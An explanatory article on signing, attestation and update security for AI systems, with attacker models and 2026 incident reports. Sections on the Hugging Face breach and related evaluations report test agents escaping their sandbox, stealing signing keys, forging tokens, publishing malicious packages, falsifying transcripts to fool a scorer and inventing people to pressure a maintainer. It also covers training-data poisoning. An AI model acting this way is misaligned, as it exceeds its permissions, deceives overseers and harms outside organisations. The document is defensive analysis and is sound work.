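# Security of code signing, attestation and update infrastructure for AI systems

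## What signatures, attestations and updates prove

People and machines use code signing, attestation and software updates to decide which programs, files and computers to trust. Before a phone runs an app, its operating system checks that a recognised developer signed it. Before a bank connects to a server, it may ask for a signed report on the software that the server has loaded. AI systems depend on the same mechanisms, but their model files also need protection. A model file holds the billions of learned numbers (the weights) that determine how the system responds, and an attacker could replace it when it is produced, stored, shipped or loaded.

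All these checks depend on secret keys, and the mathematics behind the keys is rarely the weak part. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, lists five threats to a signing system: theft of the secret key, certificates issued without authority, misplaced trust in certificates or keys, signatures on malicious code, and insecure cryptography. Only the last is a failure of mathematics. In the other four, the check runs as designed but gives the wrong answer, because the wrong person holds a key or a legitimate key holder has signed something they shouldn't have.

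In a hypothetical example, a company writes an assistant that summarises patient records. The assistant consists of ordinary program code and a model file, and it runs on rented cloud servers. A hospital must decide whether to send it records. The hospital is the relying party, meaning that it checks a signature or a report and acts on the result.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different value. To be useful for security, a hash function must be collision resistant, meaning that it is hard to find two different files with the same hash. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the hash can then check a 50-gigabyte model file, wherever it was downloaded from.

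A signature solves the problem of getting that trustworthy copy. The signer generates two keys, publishing the public key and keeping the signing key secret. To sign a file, the signer computes its hash and combines it with the signing key to produce the signature. To verify the signature, the recipient hashes the file that arrived and uses the public key to check that the signature matches the hash. Under the usual definition of security, set out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who can request signatures on any messages they choose must still have only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. The definition assumes that the attacker does not have the signing key. An attacker who has it can produce signatures as valid as the owner's, and no examination of the file can tell them apart.

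A valid signature establishes that the file has not changed since signing and that someone with access to the key signed it. Schorlemmer, Burmane and colleagues (2025) stress in *Establishing Provenance Before Coding Traditional and Next Generation Software Signing* that a signature gives no assurance of quality. They add that when a key leaks, every signature made with it loses trust, including those made by the key's rightful owner. A time stamp authority, an outside service that records when code was signed, can preserve trust in some older signatures, but only if investigators can work out when the key was stolen.

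### From source code to a release

The hospital's assistant starts as source code, which people can read and review. A build platform then fetches the other components the program needs, compiles everything and produces the file that customers will run. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the software maker's build platform and added malicious behaviour during each build, so reviewing the source could not have caught it. If the company signs the output of such a build, its signature also covers the malicious code.

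Build provenance is meant to close this gap. It is a signed record of which source, build system and process produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification now in version 1.2, grades such records. At Build Level 1, the record only has to exist, and anybody can forge it. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform that generates and signs the record itself, which makes it possible to detect tampering that occurs after the build. At Level 3, the platform must also isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key out of reach of the build steps. The platform's customer writes those steps, and an intruder might control them.

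The record helps only if someone checks it. The hospital's software has a short list of build platforms it recognises and their public keys, which it uses to verify the record's signature. It confirms that the hash in the record matches the downloaded file, then compares the platform, source repository and build settings with the values it expects for this program. The company can declare those values, or the hospital can accept the ones in the first version it sees and raise an alarm if they change. The second method works unless the first version was already bad.

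Checking SLSA provenance depends on the build platform's signing key, and even Level 3 doesn't protect against a compromise of the platform, such as by an insider. Two independent platforms can build the same source and compare the results bit for bit, but if they share a flaw, both can be compromised by the same attack. SLSA also doesn't cover whether the developers wrote secure code, whether the producer is malicious, or how well the program's dependencies were built, since each component has its own level. A company could publish the same kind of record for its model file. With a perfect record, the hospital could establish which training job produced the weights, but not whether the model invents drug doses.

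### Certificates, revocation and logs

The company now signs the finished release with its own key. The hospital needs the company's public key to verify that signature, but an attacker who can swap the release can probably also swap a key published next to it. To guard against this, the company uses a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, company, device or program. A certificate authority checks the company's identity and signs the certificate. The authority's own key usually has a certificate signed by a higher authority, and the chain continues up to a key that the hospital's computers already hold.

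That last key is a root of trust, a key or hardware component that is assumed to be sound because nothing above it can confirm that it is. (Standards documents call a stored key of this kind a trust anchor.) Whether it is trustworthy depends on how it got onto the machine and who can change it, which Cooper and colleagues describe as a question of installation, storage and management. A passed certificate check means that the certified key was controlled by someone the authority identified as the company. The check still passes if the authority made a mistake or an intruder used its systems.

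When a signing key leaks, the issuer can revoke the certificate, which means declaring it no longer valid. It publishes a list of revoked certificates or runs a service that answers queries about individual ones. Getting that declaration to everyone who checks certificates is hard. A server without an internet connection never receives the list, and some programs accept a certificate when their query goes unanswered, because rejecting it would break working software. Revoking a root certificate is even harder. No higher key exists to sign the announcement, so every machine's stored list of roots has to be changed.

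Revocation also depends on someone noticing the problem. A transparency log, a public record that only allows additions, is meant to make that more likely. The log operator regularly signs a short value that commits to the log's entire contents. Readers can use these signed values to check an inclusion proof, which shows that the log holds a given entry, and a consistency proof, which shows that today's log extends yesterday's without rewriting it. A company can spot a certificate in its name that it never requested, but only if someone monitors the log. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) says that a log does not guarantee that anyone inspected the software, but that an operator can no longer ship a malicious build quietly and then hide it.

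Newer signing systems such as Sigstore rely heavily on these logs. The developer logs in with an existing account, a certificate authority issues a certificate for a temporary key pair, and public logs record both the certificate and the signature. Schorlemmer and colleagues present this as a solution to the burden of guarding a key for years, which had kept many open-source developers from signing at all. It also leaves less for an attacker to steal after signing, but the signature check now depends on the security of the developer's login account and of the company that runs the login service.

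### The update channel

The assistant will change every few weeks, and nobody at the hospital or the cloud company will examine each version by hand. The update channel is the path new software takes to machines already in use: the company's release system, the servers that store the files, and the program on each machine that fetches and installs them. That program usually checks the new file against a public key that came with the previous installation.

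Most channels also use a name that stays the same while the file it refers to changes. When a machine requests the latest version of the assistant from a package registry, the registry returns a particular file. Whoever can change which file it returns decides what the machines install. SLSA defines the registry by this power. Where machines accept only packages signed with one key, it therefore treats access to the key as the registry and the servers as file storage.

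A valid signature on an update doesn't show that the version is current. An old release with a known security hole keeps its valid signature, so an attacker who can replay it to a machine can reintroduce the hole unless the update system has rules against this. The signature also doesn't show that the company meant to publish the release. Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security hardware, notes that a single bad software push can make an entire fleet unsafe at once, even if the hardware is trustworthy. Fixes go out through the same update channel, so a company that shuts it off in an emergency also loses its quickest way to fix anything.

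### Start-up

Even if the right release is on the server's disk, software that starts before it, such as the operating system, could alter it in memory or hide an intruder. The checks therefore have to begin when the server powers on.

Machines can check their start-up software in two ways, and many use both. Under secure boot, each piece of software verifies the signature on the next, using public keys stored in the machine's firmware, and halts if the check fails. Under measured boot, each piece records the hash of the next (a "measurement") and lets it run whatever the result. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet engineering community's reference architecture for remote attestation, illustrates measured boot with a three-layer machine. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that selects and loads an operating system. The bootloader then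 measures the kernel, the core of that system. Each layer is measured before it runs because a malicious program could lie about itself once it is running. For the same reason, the read-only code must sign the bootloader's measurement or store it where the bootloader cannot change it.

The read-only code is the root of trust for the sequence. Nothing measures it, so the relying party must rely on the manufacturer's assurances about it. Clean measurements establish which software the machine loaded at start-up, but they do not change if an intruder later gets in through a flaw in that software.

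### Remote attestation

The hospital cannot use a measurement that stays inside someone else's server. Remote attestation is a report on what software a machine loaded, signed by the machine's hardware and sent to a relying party elsewhere. AI services often combine it with a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts a program so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it.

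The relying party starts the exchange with a nonce, an unpredictable number it picks for this one occasion. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the nonce, using an attestation key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. The relying party then checks that the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain, that the measurement matches an approved reference value, and that the nonce is the one it just picked (Bicakci, 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*). Without the nonce, an operator could replay a report from before the server was tampered with. Xie and colleagues add that the report should also include the public key that the protected program uses for its network connection. Otherwise the hospital might verify one machine and send its records to another.

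Often a separate service, called the verifier, makes the comparison and signs the result, and the relying party trusts the verifier's key. In either case, the machine's state can change immediately after the report, so the relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept.

If every check passes, the hospital knows that a genuine processor loaded software with a particular hash. As Xie and colleagues put it, "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". The hash is informative only if somebody has audited the source code and can show that it produces that hash. Xie and colleagues try to make this practical with a relay that passes requests from AI agents to model providers and has 851 lines of code on its trusted path. In a pilot, they planted ten violations of the relay's security rules and had two commercial coding agents audit it; one found eight and the other found all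 ten. The test was small, but it suggests that a program this short can realistically be audited. A model file can't be, because nobody can read billions of weights and certify them harmless. The hospital can therefore confirm little more than the identity of the model, which is the most important part of the assistant.

An attestation measurement covers the model only if the operator has set up the machine to hash the model file too. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes this as an engineering commitment that not all deployments make today. A genuine report can therefore cover the operating system and the serving program but not the weights.

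Remote attestation certifies the installed software but does not guarantee what the device then computes, according to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026). A stronger variant called proof of execution adds evidence that a designated function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output. A correctly executed model can still give bad advice. Bicakci, who wants to use attested models to help assess research grants, acknowledges that a badly trained model, consistently applied, produces poor evaluations that pass every check.

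The value of attestation also depends on who controls the keys. The hospital turned to hardware reports so that it would not have to trust the cloud company, but it now has to trust the chip maker. This is an improvement if the two are separate companies, since they would have to collude to deceive the hospital. Trusted Computing Group notes that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) concludes that attestation gives no protection against a provider that controls the entire attestation infrastructure.

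### Two meanings of "attestation"

In software supply chain security, "attestation" means something different from remote attestation. SLSA uses the word for an authenticated statement about a software file, and build provenance is the main example. A build platform makes that statement once, and it applies to every copy of the file on any machine. A remote attestation report covers one machine at one time. It is signed with a key tied to the hardware, and each new nonce requires a new report.

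Confusing build provenance with machine attestation leads to bad inferences. A file with flawless build provenance may be running on a server that an intruder controls, and a genuine processor may accurately report that it has loaded a malicious program. The hash in the provenance record can serve as the reference value for the machine's report, which lets the hospital trace the software on the running server back to its source repository.

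*Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care*, an essay on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, distinguishes two kinds of hardware attestation. One reports where a key came from and how a device protects it, and the other reports which code is running. A company might use the first kind to show that its signing key is held in a tamper-resistant device, but that would not be evidence about the servers that run the assistant.

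### What a passed check is worth

Since no check is perfect, the relying party needs to know how far a pass should change its mind. Let $c$ be the share of machines that are compromised, $a$ the chance that a sound machine passes, and $b$ the chance that a compromised one passes. Among all machines, a share $cb$ is compromised and passes, and a share $(1-c)a$ is sound and passes. The share of compromised machines among those that pass is therefore

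$$P(\text{compromised} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{cb}{cb + (1-c)a}$$

In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 machines are compromised ($c$ = 2%) and 9,800 are sound. The check passes 9,702 of the sound machines ($a$ = 99%) and 2 of the compromised ones ($b$ = 1%). The risk that a machine is compromised therefore falls from 2% before the check to about 0.02% (2 in 9,704) among those that pass, a reduction by a factor of about a hundred.

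If attackers can forge reports so that every compromised machine passes, $b$ = 100%. Compromised machines then make up 200 of the 9,902 that pass, or 2.02%, compared with 2% before the check. The relying party learns almost nothing from a pass, even though every signature still verifies and the screen looks unchanged.

The failures also differ between the two cases. In the first, 296 machines fail, and 198 of them, about two thirds, are compromised. In the second, 98 machines fail and none are compromised. Operators will still pull those machines out of service, which is expensive with AI hardware. Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can lead to equipment worth millions being condemned. An operator tired of such losses will be tempted to loosen the policy or to log failures without acting on them, which would leave any compromised machine that fails the check in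 service.

How much a pass proves depends on the ratio of $b$ to $a$. If the two are equal, a pass provides no evidence, however elaborate the cryptography. Forgery can raise $b$, and so can a break-in after start-up. If the machine reports only what it loaded, an intruder who exploits a flaw in approved software passes about as often as an honest operator does. The same formula applies to files if $c$ is the share of releases that are malicious. A stolen signing key then raises $b$ close to 100% for whoever holds it.

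Some faults counted in $b$ = 1% occur independently on each machine, but a leaked root key raises $b$ for every machine that depends on it, which can be thousands. Suppose the hypothetical fleet is divided equally between two chip makers, with 100 compromised machines on each side. If the first maker's root leaks, all 100 of its compromised machines can pass, and they make up 100 of its 4,951 passing machines (2.02%). The other maker's share stays at 1 of 4,852 (0.02%). This difference supports Bicakci's suggestion to use hardware from more than one vendor for high-stakes decisions.

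A leak lower down can do similar damage if the relying party accepts reports from any genuine device of a given make, because an attacker then needs only one device's key. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors with a $1,000 device, according to Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*. Birkholz and colleagues describe a narrower policy, in which the verifier accepts only the keys it has stored for particular machines. A key taken from any other machine is then useless to the attacker, but somebody has to maintain the list of keys, and for a large fleet, trusting the manufacturer's root is far easier.

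## Who might compromise these systems and what they could gain

How often a compromised machine passes a check depends largely on the access its attacker started with. An attacker abroad has to reach a signing key through a network. An employee of the software company may use the same key every week, and the cloud company that owns the server can physically open it.

Attackers who defeat the checks can impersonate the owner of a key, so the hospital's computers install their file as if the assistant's maker had released it. If a key still works after a clean-up, they can use it to get back in (persistence). Some hide by altering the records investigators rely on or by making a tampered machine report that it is running approved software. An attacker who controls the update channel can also block repairs.

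### Criminals and state services

An outside criminal usually starts with an exposed password or token, or by phishing an employee. Either may lead to an account that can publish software. If the company's systems sign whatever that account publishes, the criminal gets a valid signature for very little money. Criminals already plant malicious code in software packages this way. Attestation keys are harder to steal remotely, but an intruder who exploits a flaw in approved software after the machine has started doesn't need one.

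Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, leave criminals off their list of leading suspects for secretly changing AI models because they expect such changes to earn less than ransomware or the sale of stolen weights. That reasoning doesn't apply to signing keys, since criminals can profit immediately from a key that makes ransomware look like a routine update.

State services are considered the most likely attackers. They have large budgets, skilled teams and a stock of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. With these, they can compromise build platforms and certificate authorities. But they also have reasons for restraint, since exposure brings retaliation and a zero-day loses much of its value once defenders notice it. A state that steals a signing key will probably use it sparingly, because each false signature is more evidence for defenders to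 find.

The attack that requires the fewest resources may be poisoning a model's training data, which doesn't require a signing key. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main danger, and they cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They also describe a lone security researcher whose text in public code repositories gave users a way around the safety rules of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Such attackers can't be sure that their text will survive the developer's filters. If it does, the developer signs the poisoned weights with its own key, and the signature, build provenance and attestation are all accurate. Signing does help against an attacker who replaces the finished model file, which is why Banerjee and Aarne recommend it at each stage of development.

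### Insiders under pressure

An employee with permission to sign can sign a malicious change without stealing anything. But if relying parties check build provenance, the employee also has to get the change past colleagues or compromise the build platform.

An insider at a certificate authority could issue a false certificate, which a transparency log might expose if someone is monitoring it. An insider at a chip maker could do more damage by certifying an attestation key that exists outside any genuine chip. Anyone holding that key could make a machine appear to run approved software when it was running something else.

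For a state, recruiting or threatening one such person may take fewer resources than breaking in. Banerjee and Aarne think the risk of prison deters some employees, but they still judge insider attacks moderately likely. As far as they know, no court has tested whether the main US computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model through access they legitimately hold. They single out executives, who can override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Requiring two people to approve each signature stops a junior employee from acting alone, but it is much weaker against a manager who can give orders to both.

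### The owner of the machine

The hospital's assistant runs on a cloud company's servers. The company can replace the public keys stored on them, withhold updates or run a different program. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that it is not unusual for an organisation to claim to run one program while outsiders suspect it of running another. A provider might, for example, save money by answering with a smaller model than the one the customer pays for.

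Remote attestation is supposed to detect this substitution. To defeat it, the owner needs an attestation key or a way to change the program after the processor has measured it. The owner has unlimited time with the hardware to look for either. The $1,000 device that extracted keys from Intel and AMD processors suggests that the cost of equipment isn't the main obstacle. An owner who succeeds gains the hospital's data and can hide the substitution.

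The owner can always block repairs without forging anything, by declining an update or switching the machine off. A trusted execution environment doesn't prevent this. Allen and colleagues attribute robust availability to blockchains, which spread the work over many operators' machines. If attestation is sound, the hospital has some protection, because the report would show the old version and the hospital could stop sending records.

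### AI agents

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to carry out a task over many steps. A company that gives an agent passwords and access to its code puts the agent in an insider's position. An agent can also steal access, as an outsider would, and it can try thousands of routes without stopping.

Banerjee and Aarne worry about agents that acquire goals their developers never intended and then tamper with the training of their successors. In the incidents of 2026, however, the agents were mostly trying to complete tests that people had set them. The motive makes little difference to the owner of a signing key, because an agent that steals the key to improve its score can make the same signatures as a spy.

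### A common scale

Discussions of AI security often rank attackers on a scale from the US research organisation RAND. Nevo and colleagues introduced the scale, called operational capacity (OC), in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on how developers could prevent the theft of weights. OC measures the effort behind a single attack.

| Level | Typical attacker | Approximate effort | Budget up to |
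|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional taking an opportunity | One person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people for several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state service, routine operation | A hundred people for a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top priority | A thousand people for years | $1 billion |

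Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these attacker categories. A developer at SL3 can probably stop most attacks up to OC3, but shouldn't expect to stop a state service. The scale lets a company say which attackers it has prepared for, which is more informative than calling its systems secure.

A security rating for the protection of model weights is a weaker guide to the protection of signing keys. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a developer can make theft slow and conspicuous by limiting outbound data. Such limits do less to protect a signing key, which fits in one short message. An intruder may not even need to copy the key if the signing service will sign whatever they submit. Banerjee and Aarne say that no equivalent framework for integrity maps the threats or defines security levels, and they offer their report as a start.

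Newer evidence also weakens the link between an attacker's budget and ability. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems, which in a real company would typically let an intruder create accounts and push software to machines. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The RAND scale would class that cost as an amateur's budget.

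An amateur couldn't simply buy the same result, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off. A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Still, the price of the technical work has fallen far below the level assumed in the scale, and lack of access to an unrestricted model and the risk of detection are now more likely than price to hold an amateur back.

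### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

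Signing keys and login tokens were central to the breach. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents worked through an internal package store, the server that supplied them with approved software. In late June, before the breach, the store accepted a forged login token with an invalid signature and returned one with a valid signature and administrator powers. On July 13, agents obtained the key the store used to sign these tokens. Six days later, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make a new administrator login, which the store accepted. OpenAI points out that the agents did not need to keep a program hidden on the server. Deleting every malicious file and account would not have locked them out while the store still trusted that key.

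At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets. They also used Hugging Face's signing material to forge a token and download a private file from a user's account. They changed a private source code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but it never reached a release.

Agents also made the name of a trusted file in OpenAI's package store point to a file of their own. Any machine that requested the trusted file by name could then have received theirs, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Other agents tried to hide what they had done. METR found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it small in scale. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read those transcripts to see how they had solved the task.

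METR's team had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand transcripts. It did not check OpenAI's report, and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside its remit, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the store's stolen key. The breach also can't be used to estimate how often a company's own coding agents will do something similar, because the circumstances were unusual. The agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products, many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and the model behind most of the activity was an unreleased prototype trained for persistence.

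The incident is better evidence about defenders. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that someone had taken over the package store at administrator level. They took the store offline and blocked the flaw, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

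### Other agents that attacked software supply chains

The breach prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anyone may open a PyPI account and publish under an unused name, so Claude didn't have to steal a key or defeat a signature.

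Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this false. The usual safeguards were also off. Claude reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was fake, partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities behind its connections. Those authorities were genuine, so Claude, as the relying party, had treated valid certificates as evidence that the internet was fake.

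AISI had a similar incident that month, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. Only that person's judgement protected the project, because a signature on the next release would have been valid with or without the malicious code.

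AISI then studied this behaviour in simulations. GPT-6 Astra completed a software supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, but it faced fewer tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra often asked permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. It still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to put everything except the listed local systems out of bounds.

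These percentages don't measure how likely Astra is to attack something in customer use. The filters were off again, and AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have detected the simulation and behaved differently as a result. OpenAI says its own evaluations show that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be right, since a model can break fewer rules on average but more in one kind of situation. AISI's result is more relevant to anyone who maintains widely used software.

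### Could an AI make every machine suspect at once?

In the worst case, a capable AI could leave people unable to trust any computer, even without breaking into all of them. A machine becomes suspect once its owner can no longer rule out a compromise, and one leaked key can make every machine that relies on it suspect. How far the suspicion spreads depends on which machines share the root of trust.

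| Root of trust | Who shares it | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's signing key | Everyone who installs that developer's software | Access to the signing service, or to the build platform that feeds it |
| An operating system maker's update key | All machines that run the system | Access to the maker's signing service, or an insider |
| Public certificate authorities | Nearly all browsers and operating systems, which hold similar lists | One authority that issues a false certificate through error, intrusion or pressure |
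| Secure boot keys | Most PCs and many servers, which ship with Microsoft's keys; Apple and phone makers use their own | Microsoft's signing service, or a flaw in a start-up program it has already signed |
| A chip maker's attestation root | All machines that attest with that maker's processors | The maker's certificate systems; one extracted chip key is enough against relying parties that accept any genuine chip |

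No single key would let an attacker compromise all of these systems. Intel's attestation root can't be used to verify AMD's processors, and a false website certificate won't make a phone install an update. Certificate authorities usually keep their root keys on devices without a network connection, so an agent would need a person's help to reach one. The keys that agents took in July signed login tokens for services at two companies, a much narrower use than that of a chip maker's or operating system's root key.

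Separate roots protect people only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each of five roots. If the attempts are independent, the chance of compromising all five is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 1% chance that all five companies depend on a product with the same undiscovered flaw, the chance of losing all five is at least 1 in 100, a thousand times higher. These numbers are invented, but the dependence is realistic. The package store that OpenAI's agents broke into was a commercial product, JFrog Artifactory, and the agents found several previously unknown flaws in it within weeks. A group of agents can also attack many companies in parallel and share what works, as the agents on the message board did.

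Making every machine suspect at once would probably take several successful attacks on different companies, some involving an insider or physical access. Nothing in the 2026 incidents comes close to that. Making one company's whole fleet suspect is much easier. After the July attack, OpenAI rebuilt the affected cluster, its database and its storage from scratch.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a way to cast suspicion on much more software without compromising the roots of trust. In their fictional scenario, set in 2028, a few AI coding agents write about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies, and Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of one of them. The agent plants subtle flaws in American software for nine months before anyone finds out. By then nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, and companies have to rewrite years of work. The scenario assumes that many companies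 rely on the same agent and that their reviewers and testing tools miss the flaws for most of a year. If both assumptions held, the attackers would not need any signing keys, because each company would sign the flawed code itself.

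## OpenAI's exposed signing certificates in 2026

OpenAI had to replace the certificates for its Mac apps twice in the spring of 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. In each case, malware hidden in an open-source package had run close enough to the signing keys that it might have copied them. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused a key, but it still had to decide how soon to revoke certificates that working apps depended on. (Its statements use "certificate" for the certificate together with its signing key. The certificate itself is public, so the danger is that someone has the key.)

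### The Axios malware

Axios is a free JavaScript library for sending requests over the web, with more than 100 million downloads a week. On March 31, attackers took over a lead maintainer's account on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, and published two versions that installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux. The versions stayed on the registry for only a few hours, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. The Hacker News' *OpenAI revokes macOS app certificate* (2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group. The group is best known for stealing cryptocurrency, so it is hard to classify as either criminals or state spies.

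That day, an automated workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions. The workflow had access to the signing key for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and two versions of the coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) blames a configuration error with two parts. The workflow identified one of its steps by a floating tag, which the tag's owner can point to new code at any time, instead of by a hash. It also had no minimum release age, a setting that blocks very recently published packages. A one-day minimum would have kept out the malicious Axios versions, though it would also delay security fixes by a day.

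OpenAI judged that the malware had probably not taken the key, based on when the malware ran, when the workflow loaded the certificate, and the order of the steps. If the malware had finished before the workflow loaded the key, for example, it would have found nothing to copy. This reasoning made theft unlikely but couldn't rule it out, and OpenAI couldn't check for a missing key because copying a key leaves the original in place.

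Replacing a safe key would take some engineering work and annoy users, but keeping a stolen one would let the thief sign malware as OpenAI. The company therefore treated the certificate as compromised, hired an outside forensics firm and released new builds of the affected apps under a new certificate.

### The second exposure

In May, OpenAI had to start again after malware reached two employees' computers. The malware came from malicious packages published from TanStack, another JavaScript project. According to The Hacker News, attackers published them after manipulating TanStack's automated build system to obtain a publishing token. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some source code repositories that the two employees could read, and confirms that the malware sent out a limited amount of credential material.

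The repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's products, and the company lists its Windows, macOS, iOS and Android keys as affected. It doesn't say whether any of those keys were among the stolen credentials. It also doesn't repeat its argument from April, when it cited the timing of the workflow as evidence that the key had not been stolen. A key stored in a repository is available to any malware that can read the repository, whereas a workflow that loads a key for one job exposes it only briefly.

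After the Axios incident, OpenAI began phasing in minimum release ages for packages, provenance checks on new packages and tighter protection of the credentials in its build systems. On May 11, 41 days after the Axios malware ran, the two employees' computers still lacked the settings that OpenAI says would have blocked the download. The company had already corrected the signing workflow, but that was a single configuration. It had many more developers' computers to update, and these install the same kinds of packages.

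A hardware device could have limited the damage in both incidents. *macOS notarization, hardware backed code signing keys and Sparkle code signing issues*, from the security company Duo, explains how the company kept its Mac signing key in a device that required a passphrase to sign and from which the key could not be exported. Malware might still request signatures while such a device is unlocked, but it can't copy the key and use it months later.

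### Notarization

Apple issues the certificates that developers use to sign Mac software, and it can revoke them. Since macOS 10.15, an app distributed outside Apple's App Store has needed both a valid signature and notarization to open under the default settings. Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* describes notarization as an automated scan for malicious content. If the scan finds no problems, Apple issues a ticket. According to Mothers Ruin Software, the ticket lists the code signatures of the programs it covers, so it can't be used for a different program. When a user first opens the app, a part of macOS called Gatekeeper looks for the ticket, either attached to the app or on Apple's servers.

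A thief with OpenAI's signing key could therefore produce a valid signature but would still need a notarization ticket from Apple. Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* says that anyone in the distribution chain can have an app notarized, so the thief might have submitted malware from another account. Changing OpenAI's notarization credentials would not have been enough to prevent this. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new notarizations of anything signed with the old certificate. Existing apps continued to open because they already had tickets.

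### Choosing a revocation date

| Choice | Honest copies signed with the old certificate | New malware signed with a stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke immediately | macOS blocks them | macOS blocks it |
| Wait, without a second check | They keep working | It opens as a genuine OpenAI app |
| Wait, with new notarizations blocked | They keep working | macOS blocks it unless the user overrides the warning |

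An invented example shows how much the second check matters. Suppose a million Macs have an old copy of an app, and half of the remaining users update each week. After four weeks, 62,500 old copies are left, so waiting spares 937,500 users a blocked app. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that someone stole the key, and that a thief could infect 2,000 Macs a day without notarization but only 20 a day with it. The expected number of infections over 28 days is

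$$0.05 \times 2{,}000 \times 28 = 2{,}800$$

without notarization, and 28 with it. Waiting without the second check is then worthwhile only if an infection is less than about 335 times as bad as a blocked app. With the check, the threshold rises to about 33,500. The benefit of waiting also shrinks, because a fifth week would spare only another 31,250 users while the daily risk stayed the same.

OpenAI said that waiting would also let users update through the app itself, which they couldn't do once revocation blocked it. Immediate revocation would have sent every user looking for a new installer at the same time, and some would have found fake ones. OpenAI warned users against installers from emails, advertisements and third-party sites, and said it would revoke the certificate earlier if it saw signs of misuse.

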